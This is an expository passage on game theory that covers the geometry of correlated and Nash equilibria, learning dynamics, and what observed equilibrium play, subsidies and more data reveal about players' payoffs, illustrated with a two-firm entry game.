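Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004), in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria*, proved that the Nash equilibria all lie on the boundary of the polytope, except in trivial games where no player's own action ever affects their payoff. A point is on the boundary if at least one of the defining inequalities holds as an equality, including those that require probabilities to be nonnegative. If a player in a Nash equilibrium never uses some action, some outcomes have probability zero. If every player uses every action, each is indifferent among their actions, so every obedience inequality holds as an equality.

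In two-player games without payoff ties, every Nash equilibrium is a corner, as in the entry game. With more players, some may not be. Suppose three firms consider a market in which an entrant earns 2 if it is alone and loses 1 otherwise. In one Nash equilibrium, each enters with probability 1 − 1/√3, about 0.42, so all eight outcomes have positive probability. At a corner, the conditions that hold with equality must determine all the probabilities. Here no probability is zero, so the only such conditions are the six obedience conditions and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Seven equations cannot determine eight probabilities, so this equilibrium is the midpoint between two other correlated equilibria rather than a corner.

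*Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) extends this counting argument to players with different numbers of actions. Apart from exceptional payoffs, a Nash equilibrium is a corner of the region if and only if at most two players randomise. When three or more randomise, some other correlated equilibrium does better by almost any measure that averages over outcomes, such as total profit.

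### When there is only one correlated equilibrium

The region can shrink to a point, as it does for penalty kicks. Let LR be the probability that the kicker shoots left and the goalkeeper dives right, and define LL, RL and RR in the same way. The kicker wants a mismatch, so obedience requires LR ≥ LL and RL ≥ RR. The goalkeeper wants a match, so it also requires LL ≥ RL and RR ≥ LR. Together these give

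LR ≥ LL ≥ RL ≥ RR ≥ LR,

which forces all four to equal 1/4. This is the Nash equilibrium in which both players choose sides at random.

If the goalkeeper can also cancel the kick, the set of correlated equilibria grows from a point to a line segment. A goal is worth 1 to the kicker, a save is worth −1, and a cancelled kick is worth 0 to both players. The kicker still picks each side half the time, and the goalkeeper cancels with any probability from 0 to 1, otherwise diving each way equally often. Every point on the segment is a Nash equilibrium, including those in the middle. This does not contradict the boundary result, because the segment has no interior within the five-dimensional set of all distributions. In *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria*, Viossat shows that a Nash equilibrium can lie in the middle of the polytope of correlated equilibria only if every suggestion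 leaves the player indifferent among all the actions that any correlated equilibrium uses. All two-player zero-sum games have this property.

If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, it is a Nash equilibrium, since the polytope always contains at least one Nash equilibrium. Viossat (2009) proved in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* that after any small enough change in the payoffs, such a game still has a unique correlated equilibrium, in which players use the same actions as before. In some three-player games with a unique Nash equilibrium, however, an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can create more Nash equilibria, so some games have a single Nash equilibrium and many correlated ones. According to *Strong robustness to incomplete information and the uniqueness of a correlated equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium remains a good prediction when players are only nearly sure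 of their own payoffs if and only if it is the unique correlated equilibrium.

The Nash equilibria don't limit how large the region can be. *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games* (Lehrer, Solan and Viossat, 2010) shows that in two-player games the correlated equilibrium payoffs can form any convex polygon that contains the Nash payoffs. It also shows that games with almost identical payoffs can have very different polygons.

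### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A player in a correlated equilibrium hears the suggestion and then decides whether to obey. In a coarse correlated equilibrium the player decides beforehand, either committing to follow every suggestion or choosing one fixed action and hearing nothing. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, have in mind firms that delegate their decisions to a platform or a cartel. The condition is

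Σₐ P(a) · [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every fixed action a′,

where a₋ᵢ is the others' part of the outcome a. It adds up the obedience inequalities over all the suggestions player i might hear, so every correlated equilibrium satisfies it.

In the entry game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same. A firm that always enters changes its behaviour only when it would have been told to stay out, which gives the same inequality as before. The two can differ when players have three actions. Rock-paper-scissors has one correlated equilibrium, in which both players choose independently and at random. But suppose a mediator always has both players make the same choice, with each of the three choices equally likely. Each player expects 0, and no fixed action does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a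 player told to play rock would know the other player was also playing rock and would switch to paper.

For someone inferring payoffs, the weaker condition is safer as a claim about behaviour, but more payoffs will fit the same data.

### Learning leads to the region

Players who learn from experience can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* studies a rule called regret matching. If a player's last action was j, their regret for not having played another action k is how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had played k every time they played j. The player switches to each k with a probability proportional to that regret and otherwise repeats j. Players need to know their own payoffs and the history of play, but not anyone else's payoffs.

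If z(a, b) is the fraction of past periods in which player i played a and the others played b, the average gain from having played k in place of j is

Σ_b z(j, b) · [uᵢ(k, b) − uᵢ(j, b)].

This is the left side of an obedience inequality with its sign reversed. All regrets therefore go to zero exactly when the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that this happens with probability one if everyone follows the rule. Foster and Vohra had shown in 1997 that play also approaches this set when players respond optimally to calibrated forecasts, in which events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Under a weaker kind of learning, in which players only come to do as well as their best fixed action, play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

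These results concern the whole set of correlated equilibria, and the frequencies need not settle at any one point in it. In the entry game, suppose the firms use regret matching and firm 1 happens to enter in the first month while firm 2 stays out. Neither has any regret, so neither ever switches, and firm 1 keeps the market permanently. If firm 2 had entered instead, it would have kept the market, with the same payoffs and the same rule. If both enter at first, both regret it, and which one leaves is random.

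Hart and Mas-Colell note that the frequencies either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or lie outside the region infinitely often. If they stayed inside from some period on, regrets would be zero, nobody would switch, and the last outcome would repeat forever. An observer with a finite record should therefore expect the obedience inequalities to hold only approximately. In a variant of the rule, expected regrets after t periods shrink in proportion to 1/√t, so halving them takes four times as many periods.

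So even with a long record of learning players, an analyst can expect average play to be near the region but can't tell from the record where. To make a single prediction, the analyst needs another rule, such as the one Waugh and colleagues use, which picks the most random distribution that meets their conditions.

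## Which payoffs fit an equilibrium that is observed perfectly?

Suppose an observer has watched the same players long enough to know the exact probability of every action. The observer also knows that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but not what the payoffs are. Many different payoffs would still fit, and some of them imply opposite responses to the same policy.

### The feasible payoff set

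In a two-player game, let u₁(i, j) be player 1's payoff from action i when player 2 chooses j, and let yⱼ be the probability that player 2 chooses j. By Nash's test, all the actions in player 1's support must pay the same on average, and no other action may pay more. Barbara and colleagues use this to describe the feasible payoff set. If player 1 uses action i, then for every other action k

Σⱼ yⱼ · [u₁(i, j) − u₁(k, j)] = 0 if player 1 also uses k,

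Σⱼ yⱼ · [u₁(i, j) − u₁(k, j)] ≥ 0 if player 1 never uses k.

The observer knows every yⱼ, so these conditions are linear in the payoffs. Each player's conditions involve only that player's payoffs, so the observer can work out the set of payoffs that fit for each player separately, then combine any member of one set with any member of the other.

An action that a player uses, however rarely, gives an equation that the player's payoffs must satisfy, while an action that they never use gives only an inequality. The set of payoffs that fit is therefore much smaller for a firm that enters once in a million months than for a firm that never enters, and a finite sample may not distinguish the two firms.

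The obedience inequalities play the same role for correlated equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out that probabilities and payoffs enter these inequalities symmetrically, so if we fix the probabilities instead of the payoffs, the inequalities define the set of feasible payoffs rather than the set of correlated equilibria.

### What no equilibrium can reveal

Some changes to payoffs never affect equilibrium play. One is multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, which multiplies both sides of every comparison. Another is adding a term that depends only on the other players' actions. If player 1's payoff rises by bⱼ whenever player 2 chooses j, then bⱼ appears in both u₁(i, j) and u₁(k, j) and cancels when the two are compared.

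In the entry game, suppose we add 5 to firm 1's payoffs whenever firm 2 enters. Firm 1 then earns 4 if both firms enter and 5 if only firm 2 does, instead of −1 and 0. Entering still lowers its payoff by 1 when firm 2 enters, so it behaves the same way. But firm 1 is now better off with a rival, and would pay to attract one. An observer who sets the payoff from staying out to zero can still predict entry correctly, but can't conclude from play that competition harms firms.

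In the extreme case, a payoff consists only of such a term, so the player's own action never affects it. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) call these payoffs trivial in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, and note that every distribution over outcomes is an equilibrium if all players have them. Kuleshov and Schrijvers' requirement that a player's payoffs sum to one excludes all-zero payoffs, but still allows other trivial payoffs. In the entry game, a firm that earned 1/4 in all four outcomes would meet the requirement and still fit any play.

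Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that no other changes of this kind are always harmless. He considers transformations that replace each payoff by some function of that same payoff, possibly with a different function for each player and outcome. The only ones that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game are positive scaling and the addition of a term that depends on the others' actions. The argument runs as follows:

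1. If all players but one have constant payoffs, the Nash equilibria are exactly the situations in which the remaining player chooses a best response. A transformation that preserves equilibria in every game must therefore preserve best responses.
2. The function can't depend on the player's own action, because it would then favour some actions over others.
3. The function must treat equal payoff differences equally. When the others randomise, a player weighs a gain in one case against a loss in another, and changing their relative size would change the player's choice.
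4. The function must also be increasing, and an increasing function that turns equal differences into equal differences is a straight line.

For example, cubing every payoff in the entry game turns 2 into 8 and leaves −1 and 0 unchanged. Each firm still ranks the outcomes the same way, so both pure equilibria remain. But a firm is now indifferent when its rival enters with probability 8/9 instead of 2/3, so the mixed equilibrium changes.

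Tewolde's theorem concerns payoff changes that preserve every equilibrium in every game. An observer who has seen one equilibrium needs payoffs that fit only that one, which allows many more changes.

### What remains in the entry game

The entry game has eight payoffs, four for each firm. Equilibrium depends only on the differences between entering and staying out, because any term that depends only on the rival's action cancels. Let d_O be a firm's gain from entering when its rival is out, and d_E its gain from entering when its rival is in. For both firms, the true values are d_O = 2 and d_E = −1. Multiplying a firm's two gains by the same positive number doesn't change the equilibria either, so only the direction of the point (d_O, d_E) from the origin can matter. Marris and colleagues describe every non-trivial two-by-two game in this way, with one angle for each player.

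If the rival enters with probability q, a firm expects to gain (1 − q)·d_O + q·d_E from entering. This gain must be at least zero if the firm always enters, at most zero if it never does, and exactly zero if it mixes.

| Observed play | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 in, firm 2 out | d_O ≥ 0 | d_E ≤ 0 |
| Firm 2 in, firm 1 out | d_E ≤ 0 | d_O ≥ 0 |
| Each enters with probability 2/3 | d_O = −2d_E | d_O = −2d_E |
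| Coin toss (correlated) | d_O ≥ 0 and d_E ≤ 0 | d_O ≥ 0 and d_E ≤ 0 |

The observer learns only the sign of each firm's gain from entering, given its rival's choice, from a pure equilibrium. When firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out, the data don't show how firm 1 would fare against a rival or how firm 2 would fare alone. Half of all payoff directions remain possible for each firm, so a quarter of all pairs of directions remain. The coin toss is more informative because the observer sees each firm respond both to a rival's presence and to its absence. It leaves a quarter of the directions for each firm, or one pair in sixteen.

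The mixed equilibrium gives the ratio between d_O and d_E but not their signs. The true values (2, −1) fit, and so do (−2, 1).

### One observation, opposite games

Multiplying a player's payoffs by −1 turns their best actions into their worst. If a firm mixes between its only two actions in equilibrium, mixing is still optimal after this change, because both actions give it the same expected payoff.

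With d_O = −2 and d_E = 1, a firm loses 2 if it enters alone and gains 1 if both enter. This might describe two shops on an empty street that only attract customers if both open. Firms here want to match each other's choice, whereas in the original game they want to do the opposite. The two games are as far apart as games of this size can be on the distance measure that Marris and colleagues propose, which adds up the angles between each player's payoffs in the two games.

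The observer can also pair one firm's original payoffs with the other's reversed payoffs. Apart from scale and trivial payoffs, four games therefore fit.

| Firm 1's (d_O, d_E) | Firm 2's (d_O, d_E) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | One firm in, the other out |
| (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | Both in, or both out |
| (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | None |
| (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | None |

In the last two games, one firm wants to match its rival's choice and the rival wants to differ, as in penalty kicks, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

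These differences matter as soon as someone changes the game. Suppose the government pays each firm a subsidy s for entering, which adds s to both d_O and d_E. If the firms keep mixing, each enters with the probability that makes its rival indifferent,

q = (d_O + s) / (d_O − d_E).

A subsidy of s = 0.3 raises the entry rate from 0.667 to 2.3/3 = 0.767 in the original game but lowers it to 1.7/3 = 0.567 in the matching game. In the matching game, a firm enters only if its rival is likely enough to enter too. The subsidy lowers the probability it requires, so the rival must enter less often for the firm to remain indifferent. An observer with perfect data on the mixed equilibrium therefore can't tell whether the subsidy would raise or lower entry.

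The size of the effect is also unknown. If d_O and d_E were 4 and −2, the entry rate would rise only to 0.717, because the same subsidy would be smaller relative to the payoffs. If the payoffs were small enough, the subsidy would make entering worthwhile whatever the rival does, so both firms would always enter. Across all feasible payoffs that are the same for both firms, the new entry rate could be any number from 0 to 1 except 2/3.

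Outside information can determine both the signs and the sizes of the payoffs. If the observer knows that a lone entrant makes a profit, only the original signs fit. If they also know that this profit is 2, then d_E must be −1, and they can calculate the effect of the subsidy exactly.

The observer can still make some predictions without such information. If firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out, subsidizing only firm 1 preserves that equilibrium under every feasible payoff, since it only strengthens firm 1's reason to enter. But a subsidy of any size for firm 2 might bring it in. The true threshold is 1, which the observer can't infer from the observed play.

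### Larger games leave more payoffs free

The entry game is the best case for the observer because each player has only two actions. Suppose instead that two players each have n actions and use all of them, so that every equilibrium condition is an equation. Each player has n² payoffs. Adding terms that depend only on the other player's action leaves the equilibria unchanged, which removes n of these numbers, and Marris and colleagues prove that no linear adjustment can remove more without changing the equilibria of some games. Fixing the scale of the payoffs removes one more. The equilibrium supplies n − 1 equations per player, which leaves n² − n − 1 − (n − 1) = n(n − 2) free numbers per player. This is zero when n = 2 and grows with n.

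| Actions per player | Payoffs per player | Equations from one equilibrium | Numbers still free after removing terms and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 80 |

When each player has two actions, the observed equilibrium leaves only a choice between two opposite directions for a player's payoffs. When each has ten, it gives nine equations for a player's hundred payoffs. Actions a player never uses give inequalities instead of equations, so even more payoffs fit.

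### Recovered payoffs can have new equilibria

People usually recover payoffs in order to use them, for instance to predict play after a change or to train a machine to behave well. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers rewards (the payoffs collected at each step) from demonstrations of good behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that when several players interact, the recovered rewards fit the observed equilibrium but may also have other equilibria that do badly under the true rewards.

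In their example, two players each choose A or B once, and their choices fix the rewards in every later period.

| First choices (player 1, player 2) | True rewards at first | True reward to each, every later period | Recovered rewards at first | Recovered reward to each, every later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| A, B | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| B, A | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
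| B, B | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The true game has two pure equilibria, in which both players choose A or both choose B. The observer sees both choose A, and the recovered rewards make this an equilibrium. But the same rewards also make it an equilibrium for player 1 to choose A and player 2 to choose B. Player 2 gets 2 and then 1 in each period, as much as by choosing A. Player 1 gets −1 and then 1 in each period, and would do worse by switching to B. The same holds with the players' roles reversed.

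Under the true rewards, players who choose differently never earn anything. Suppose they value a reward next period at β = 0.99 times the same reward now. If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, either could have earned 2 + 0.99/0.01 = 101 by matching the other. This regret increases with 1/(1 − β), so it grows without limit as players become more patient and β approaches 1.

Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for every method that returns non-constant rewards fitting one equilibrium, but their proof uses only one bad choice of rewards. It shows that rewards can fit the observed equilibrium and still be bad, but it doesn't show that every method would return such rewards.

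The example also depends on exact ties. Each new equilibrium exists only because one player is indifferent between it and the observed one. If the recovered reward for both choosing A were 2.1 instead of 2, neither would be an equilibrium.

New equilibria can arise without ties, though. In the low-cost version of the entry game, firm 1 earns 0.5 even when both firms enter, and the only equilibrium has firm 1 in and firm 2 out. An observer who sees this equilibrium learns that firm 1's d_O is at least 0 and firm 2's d_E is at most 0. The original payoffs, with d_O = 2 and d_E = −1 for both firms, meet these conditions, but they also have a strict equilibrium in which firm 2 enters and firm 1 stays out. If firm 1 followed that equilibrium in the true game, it would give up 0.5.

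Recovered payoffs can also leave out equilibria of the original game. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which one can catch alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. An observer who sees both hunt stag learns only that stag is at least as good as hare against a stag hunter. Freihaut and Ramponi give feasible payoffs of 2 each if both hunt stag, 0 each if they choose differently and −1 each if both hunt hare. Stag is then better whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium.

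Freihaut and Ramponi also report better results from an experiment in which two agents each had to reach a goal on a three-by-three grid. The researchers recovered rewards from equilibrium play and tested them on two altered grids, one where some moves succeeded only half the time and one where an obstacle blocked the way. Agents that copied the observed moves did well at first on the original grid, but one of them never reached its goal on the grid with the obstacle. Agents trained on the recovered rewards adapted better once the researchers had enough data. The method chose rewards under which an agent would lose as much as possible by deviating from the observed equilibrium, which helps avoid ties like those in the A and B example.

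### What would prevent new equilibria

As one remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi propose requiring the recovered rewards to fit all the equilibria of the true game. This works well in the original entry game. The two pure equilibria give d_O ≥ 0 and d_E ≤ 0 for both firms, and the mixed one gives d_O = −2d_E, so only scale remains free. Any non-zero payoffs that fit all three equilibria have no other equilibria.

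But the requirement doesn't help when the true game has only one equilibrium, as in the version with low costs. The observer has then seen every equilibrium, yet payoffs that create an extra one still fit. To rule those payoffs out, the observer would also need to know that no other equilibria exist. This is a demanding condition. Tewolde cites a proof by Ye Du that even checking whether two games have the same Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, so no fast method for it is known.

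Another remedy relies on players who choose partly at random, to a degree the observer knows. In such a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but use every action, so the observer gets equations instead of inequalities. The known degree of randomness also fixes the scale of the payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) apply this to a stag hunt with the same payoffs for both hunters, who hunt stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. The observer can work out that stag beats hare by about 3 against a stag hunter and that hare beats stag by about 1 against a hare hunter, which matches the true game. The payoffs remain unknown because a term that depends on the other hunter's action is still free. In simulations of the A and B game, rewards recovered from this kind of play introduced no new pure equilibria.

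Freihaut and Ramponi present such games as having a single equilibrium, which would also settle which one the players are in, but this holds only if players randomise enough. For example, if each firm in the entry game enters with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/0.2)), where g is its expected gain from entering, there is one equilibrium in which firm 1 enters almost always and firm 2 enters about 0.7% of the time, and another with the roles reversed.

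A third condition is that each player's reward is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and one that depends on the other player's. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, under this condition, an observer with data from two suitably different environments can recover rewards up to a constant. In a game played once, however, the condition removes the interaction between the players. In the entry game, it would make d_O equal to d_E, so a firm would enter or stay out regardless of what its rival does. The game's payoffs of 2 and −1 violate this condition. The condition is less restrictive in games with several stages, where players can still affect each other by changing which situation comes next.

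### What play could refute

If so many payoffs fit, could any behaviour show that players are not in equilibrium? Economists have studied the same question for shoppers, using revealed-preference analysis to check whether a record of prices and purchases could come from someone who maximises a fixed utility. Kuleshov and Schrijvers extend this idea to games. Each observed equilibrium adds linear inequalities on the payoffs, and the observations refute the model if no payoffs satisfy every inequality.

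One equilibrium of one game can never identify the payoffs, because zero payoffs fit any behavior. Excluding trivial payoffs does not solve this in the entry game. Suppose a firm's rival enters with probability q. If the firm gains d_O = q from entering when the rival stays out and d_E = −(1 − q) when the rival enters, it is indifferent, so these payoffs fit whatever it does. Observing several games with the same unknown payoffs is not enough either, since zero payoffs fit all of them. Consumer theory has the same problem, which economists avoid by assuming that people always want more of something.

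An observer who knows something about a game's payoffs can rule out some outcomes as equilibria. For example, if they know that a lone entrant makes a profit, then two firms that both stay out for certain can't be in equilibrium, because either would gain by entering.

Knowing how payoffs changed can also be enough to refute the model. Suppose firm 1 always enters, and firm 2 enters without a subsidy but stays out with a subsidy of 0.3. The first observation requires d_E ≥ 0 for firm 2 and the second requires d_E + 0.3 ≤ 0, so no payoffs fit both. Observing each firm enter with probability 2/3 both before and after the subsidy would also refute the model, because 2/3 is the one entry rate that no feasible payoffs predict.

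Without information about payoffs, Nash equilibrium predicts only that players randomise independently. Play that looks like the coin toss would refute this prediction, though the firms could still be in a correlated equilibrium or switching between the two pure equilibria.

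## What do more data, and data from altered games, add?

An observer who watches the same equilibrium for longer can measure more precisely how often each firm enters. This brings the estimate closer to the feasible payoff set, but the set stays the same size. To shrink it, the observer needs to see play after the payoffs change in a known way.

### More observations of the same equilibrium

So far the observer has known the exact probability of every action. Barbara and colleagues study an observer who sees only the actions played. Two players, each with n actions, repeatedly play the same equilibrium, and the observer estimates the feasible payoff set from the actions they take.

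They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. The gap between two payoff tables is the largest difference between matching entries. Each table in either set has a smallest gap to a table in the other set, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these. If it is small, every table in each set has a close match in the other. Barbara and colleagues keep all payoffs between −1 and 1, since otherwise the sets would be unbounded.

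In the mixed equilibrium of the entry game, more data steadily improves the estimate of the ratio between firm 1's payoff differences. If firm 2 enters with probability q, then firm 1's d_O must be q/(1 − q) times −d_E, and the true ratio is 2. After 1,000 months, the observed entry rate is typically off by about 0.015, which puts the estimated ratio between about 1.87 and 2.14. After 100,000 months, the range is about 1.99 to 2.01. Even unlimited data would narrow the payoffs only to the line d_O = −2d_E.

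### Actions that players rarely use

The estimate can fail badly when a player uses some action very rarely. Barbara and colleagues show this with a two-by-two example, which they state in losses rather than payoffs. In terms of the entry game, suppose firm 2 always enters, and compare two possibilities for firm 1:

- If firm 1 never enters, it must do at least as well by staying out, so d_E ≤ 0.
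- If firm 1 enters with some small probability π, it must be indifferent, so d_E = 0.

Payoffs of 1 for staying out and −1 for entering fit the first case. The closest payoffs that fit the second are 0 for both actions, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of payoffs is 1, however small π is. Any estimate is therefore at least 1/2 away from at least one of the sets.

The observer can tell the two cases apart only by seeing firm 1 enter. If π is one in a thousand, the observer needs nearly 3,000 months of data for a 95% chance of seeing this. If π is one in a million, the observer needs nearly 3 million months. Since π can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough for every exact equilibrium. This is also true if the observer knows the game is zero-sum.

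Barbara and colleagues therefore add an assumption that Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use for a single decision-maker. Every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability π_min. If the observer wants an error below ε, except with probability δ, then in the worst case the number of observations must be at least a constant times

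log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The term with π_min is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use, and it grows roughly like 1/π_min. The term with ε is the number needed to estimate the probabilities of those actions once the observer knows which they are. Halving the error quadruples this second number, which also grows with the number of actions.

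In the mixed equilibrium of the entry game, each firm enters with probability 2/3 and stays out with probability 1/3. Within ten months, there is about a 97% chance that both firms will have taken both actions, so almost all the data is needed to estimate how often they take each one.

A simple method needs no more observations than this, up to logarithmic factors. The observer calculates how often each player took each action and finds all payoffs for which these frequencies are an equilibrium. Small errors in the frequencies cause only small errors in the payoffs, as with the ratio above.

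### Players who are only nearly in equilibrium

The problem with rare actions becomes less severe if players are only approximately in equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret is at most a known tolerance α. If firm 1 enters with probability π against a certain entrant, its average loss compared with staying out is −π·d_E, which can't exceed α. The loss each time it enters, −d_E, can therefore be large if the firm enters rarely enough.

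| Firm 1's entry rate | Payoffs that fit exactly | Payoffs that fit with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 ≤ d_E ≤ 0 | −2 ≤ d_E ≤ 0.20 |
| 5% | d_E = 0 | −2 ≤ d_E ≤ 0.21 |

With the tolerance, the two sets are nearly identical, so it hardly matters whether the observer can tell the two entry rates apart.

As the tolerance α shrinks, however, the observer needs more data. Suppose α is 0.1. If firm 1 enters 5% of the time, every negative d_E down to −2 still fits, because the average loss is at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If it enters 6.5% of the time, d_E can't be below −0.1/0.065, or about −1.54. The observer therefore has to distinguish 5% from 6.5%. With α at 0.01, almost the same two sets of d_E values arise from entry rates of 0.5% and 0.65%. The observer needs about as many entries as before to tell these rates apart, but entries are ten times rarer, so collecting them takes about ten times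 as many months.

Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of observations must be at least a constant times (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), and that the simple method achieves this rate when ε is small. An observer who suspects that players in an exact equilibrium use some actions very rarely can also choose a positive tolerance. The resulting set contains the true payoffs and others that fit only approximately.

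These results assume that the players' strategies stay fixed. They don't cover players who are still learning how to play.

### A known subsidy

Now suppose the observer also sees the firms after the government starts paying each of them 0.3 for entering. Before the subsidy each firm entered with probability 2/3, and afterwards each enters with probability 2.3/3, or about 0.767. Each firm must be indifferent both times, so

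(1/3)·d_O + (2/3)·d_E = 0,

(0.7/3)·(d_O + 0.3) + (2.3/3)·(d_E + 0.3) = 0.

The first equation gives d_O = −2d_E. Substituting this into the second gives 0.9·d_E = −0.9, so d_E = −1 and d_O = 2, which are the true values.

The subsidy fixes the scale because its size is known in the same units as the payoffs. It fixes the signs because entry rises in the original game and would fall in the matching game. If q₀ and q₁ are the entry rates before and after a subsidy s, we can write the solution as

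d_O − d_E = s / (q₁ − q₀), and d_O = q₀·(d_O − d_E).

If only firm 1 receives the subsidy, its entry rate stays at 2/3 and firm 2's rises to 0.767. The observer then learns firm 1's payoffs exactly but still knows only that d_O = −2d_E for firm 2.

This calculation assumes, among other things, that the payoffs are otherwise the same in both periods. Suppose demand also improves when the subsidy starts, which adds 0.1 to the payoff from entering. The entry rate then rises to 0.8, and an observer who attributes the whole increase to the subsidy concludes that d_O is 1.5 and d_E is −0.75. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, make the same assumption about payoffs and note that without it each observation would be a separate game.

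The observer must also know the size of the change, and the firms must value a unit of subsidy as much as a unit of profit. The firms must also be in the mixed equilibrium both before and after the subsidy. If firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out after the subsidy, the observer gets inequalities instead of a second equation. For firm 2, d_E must be at most −0.3, which rules out the matching game. For firm 1, d_O must be at least −0.3, so d_O could be positive or negative.

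### Payments when firms don't mix

Known payments can also reveal payoffs in pure equilibria, but the observer has to control for the rival's response. Suppose firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out, and the government offers firm 2 a subsidy of 1.2. Firm 2 enters, since it would gain 0.2 even if firm 1 stayed, and firm 1 then leaves. An observer who sees only the final outcome can't tell whether the subsidy was enough to cover firm 2's loss from competing or whether the firms switched to the other equilibrium.

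The government can avoid this by also paying firm 1 enough that it enters whatever firm 2 does. If firm 2 then stays out with a subsidy of 0.9 and enters with one of 1.1, its loss from competing must be between 0.9 and 1.1. The government can also keep firm 1 out with a large tax, then gradually raise a tax on firm 2 until it stops entering, to find how much firm 2 gains from entering alone. In both cases firm 1's action is certain, so the observer doesn't need to know which equilibrium the firms would otherwise choose.

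Economists usually can't make such payments, so they look for characteristics that affect one firm's payoff and vary between markets, such as an airline's distance from its hub. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls these observable payoff shifters. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) proves that player-specific shifters with a wide enough range identify the payoff parameters, even if players follow a weaker rule than pure Nash equilibrium. With a narrower range, the data still reduce the set of payoffs that fit. In a simulated entry game in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022), this set was smaller when a firm-specific characteristic could be −1 or 1 than when it could be −0.5 or 0.5.

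Trying payments one after another works only if players respond to the current payment alone. A player who learns from experience also responds to earlier payments, and may keep choosing an action because it used to pay well. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the principal, the party that makes the payments, also learn. With one player, the principal adjusts the payments to make the player's total reward as low as possible, while the player tries to make it as high as possible. Over time, the average payments cancel the differences between the player's own payoffs. If entering costs a firm 1 relative to staying out, the principal ends up paying about 1 more for entering.

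With several players, the principal uses signals to learn each player's payoffs separately. The players need not be in equilibrium, as long as each player's average regret goes to zero quickly enough. The method learns all payoffs to precision ε, except for terms that depend only on the other players' actions. The number of rounds required grows like 1/ε² and as a fixed power of the number of outcomes.

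### How much variation is enough?

An observer needs more altered versions to recover payoffs in a larger game. Suppose two players have n actions each and use all of them. To compare two of player 1's actions, the observer must learn n payoff differences, one for each action of player 2. Each observed equilibrium gives one equation in these differences, so the observer needs at least n equilibria with known payoff changes. None of player 2's mixed strategies in these equilibria can be a weighted combination of the others. Two equilibria are enough for the entry game, but at least ten are needed when each player has ten actions.

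Games with several periods also need another kind of variation, because players care about how today's actions affect the future. Suppose we raise a firm's payoffs in each state of the market by an amount h that depends on the state, and subtract the discounted value of h that the firm expects in the next state. Every action in a state then becomes more valuable by the same amount, so the firm's choices don't change. Liu and Lin show that seeing more rival strategies can't rule out this change if payoffs are otherwise unrestricted. The observer must also see firms with the same payoffs play in environments where actions affect future states differently. With two states and two actions for each of two firms, the observer needs at least three rival strategies and two such environments. This determines a firm's eight payoffs up to a constant. The result assumes that the observer knows how firms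 discount the future and the distribution of random shocks to their profits.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Liu and Lin give the example of three rival entry rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. These differ enough to identify payoffs with perfect data, but a finite sample would give only imprecise estimates.

The same happens in the entry game if the subsidy is too small. Suppose the observer has 1,000 months of data without a subsidy and 1,000 with one. The difference between the two observed entry rates is typically off by about 0.02. With a subsidy of 0.3, the true difference is 0.1, so the estimate of d_O − d_E will typically fall between 2.5 and 3.75, against a true value of 3. With a subsidy of 0.03, the true difference is 0.01. The observed entry rate would then be lower with the subsidy than without it nearly a third of the time, and the observer would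 wrongly conclude that the firms are playing the matching game. To get an estimate as precise as with the larger subsidy, the observer would need about 100 times as much data.

Liu and Lin find the same relationship in their model when each rival affects payoffs separately. If a payoff depends jointly on two rivals' actions, a tenfold reduction in variation requires about 10,000 times as much data, because the joint effect is visible only when both rivals' strategies change.

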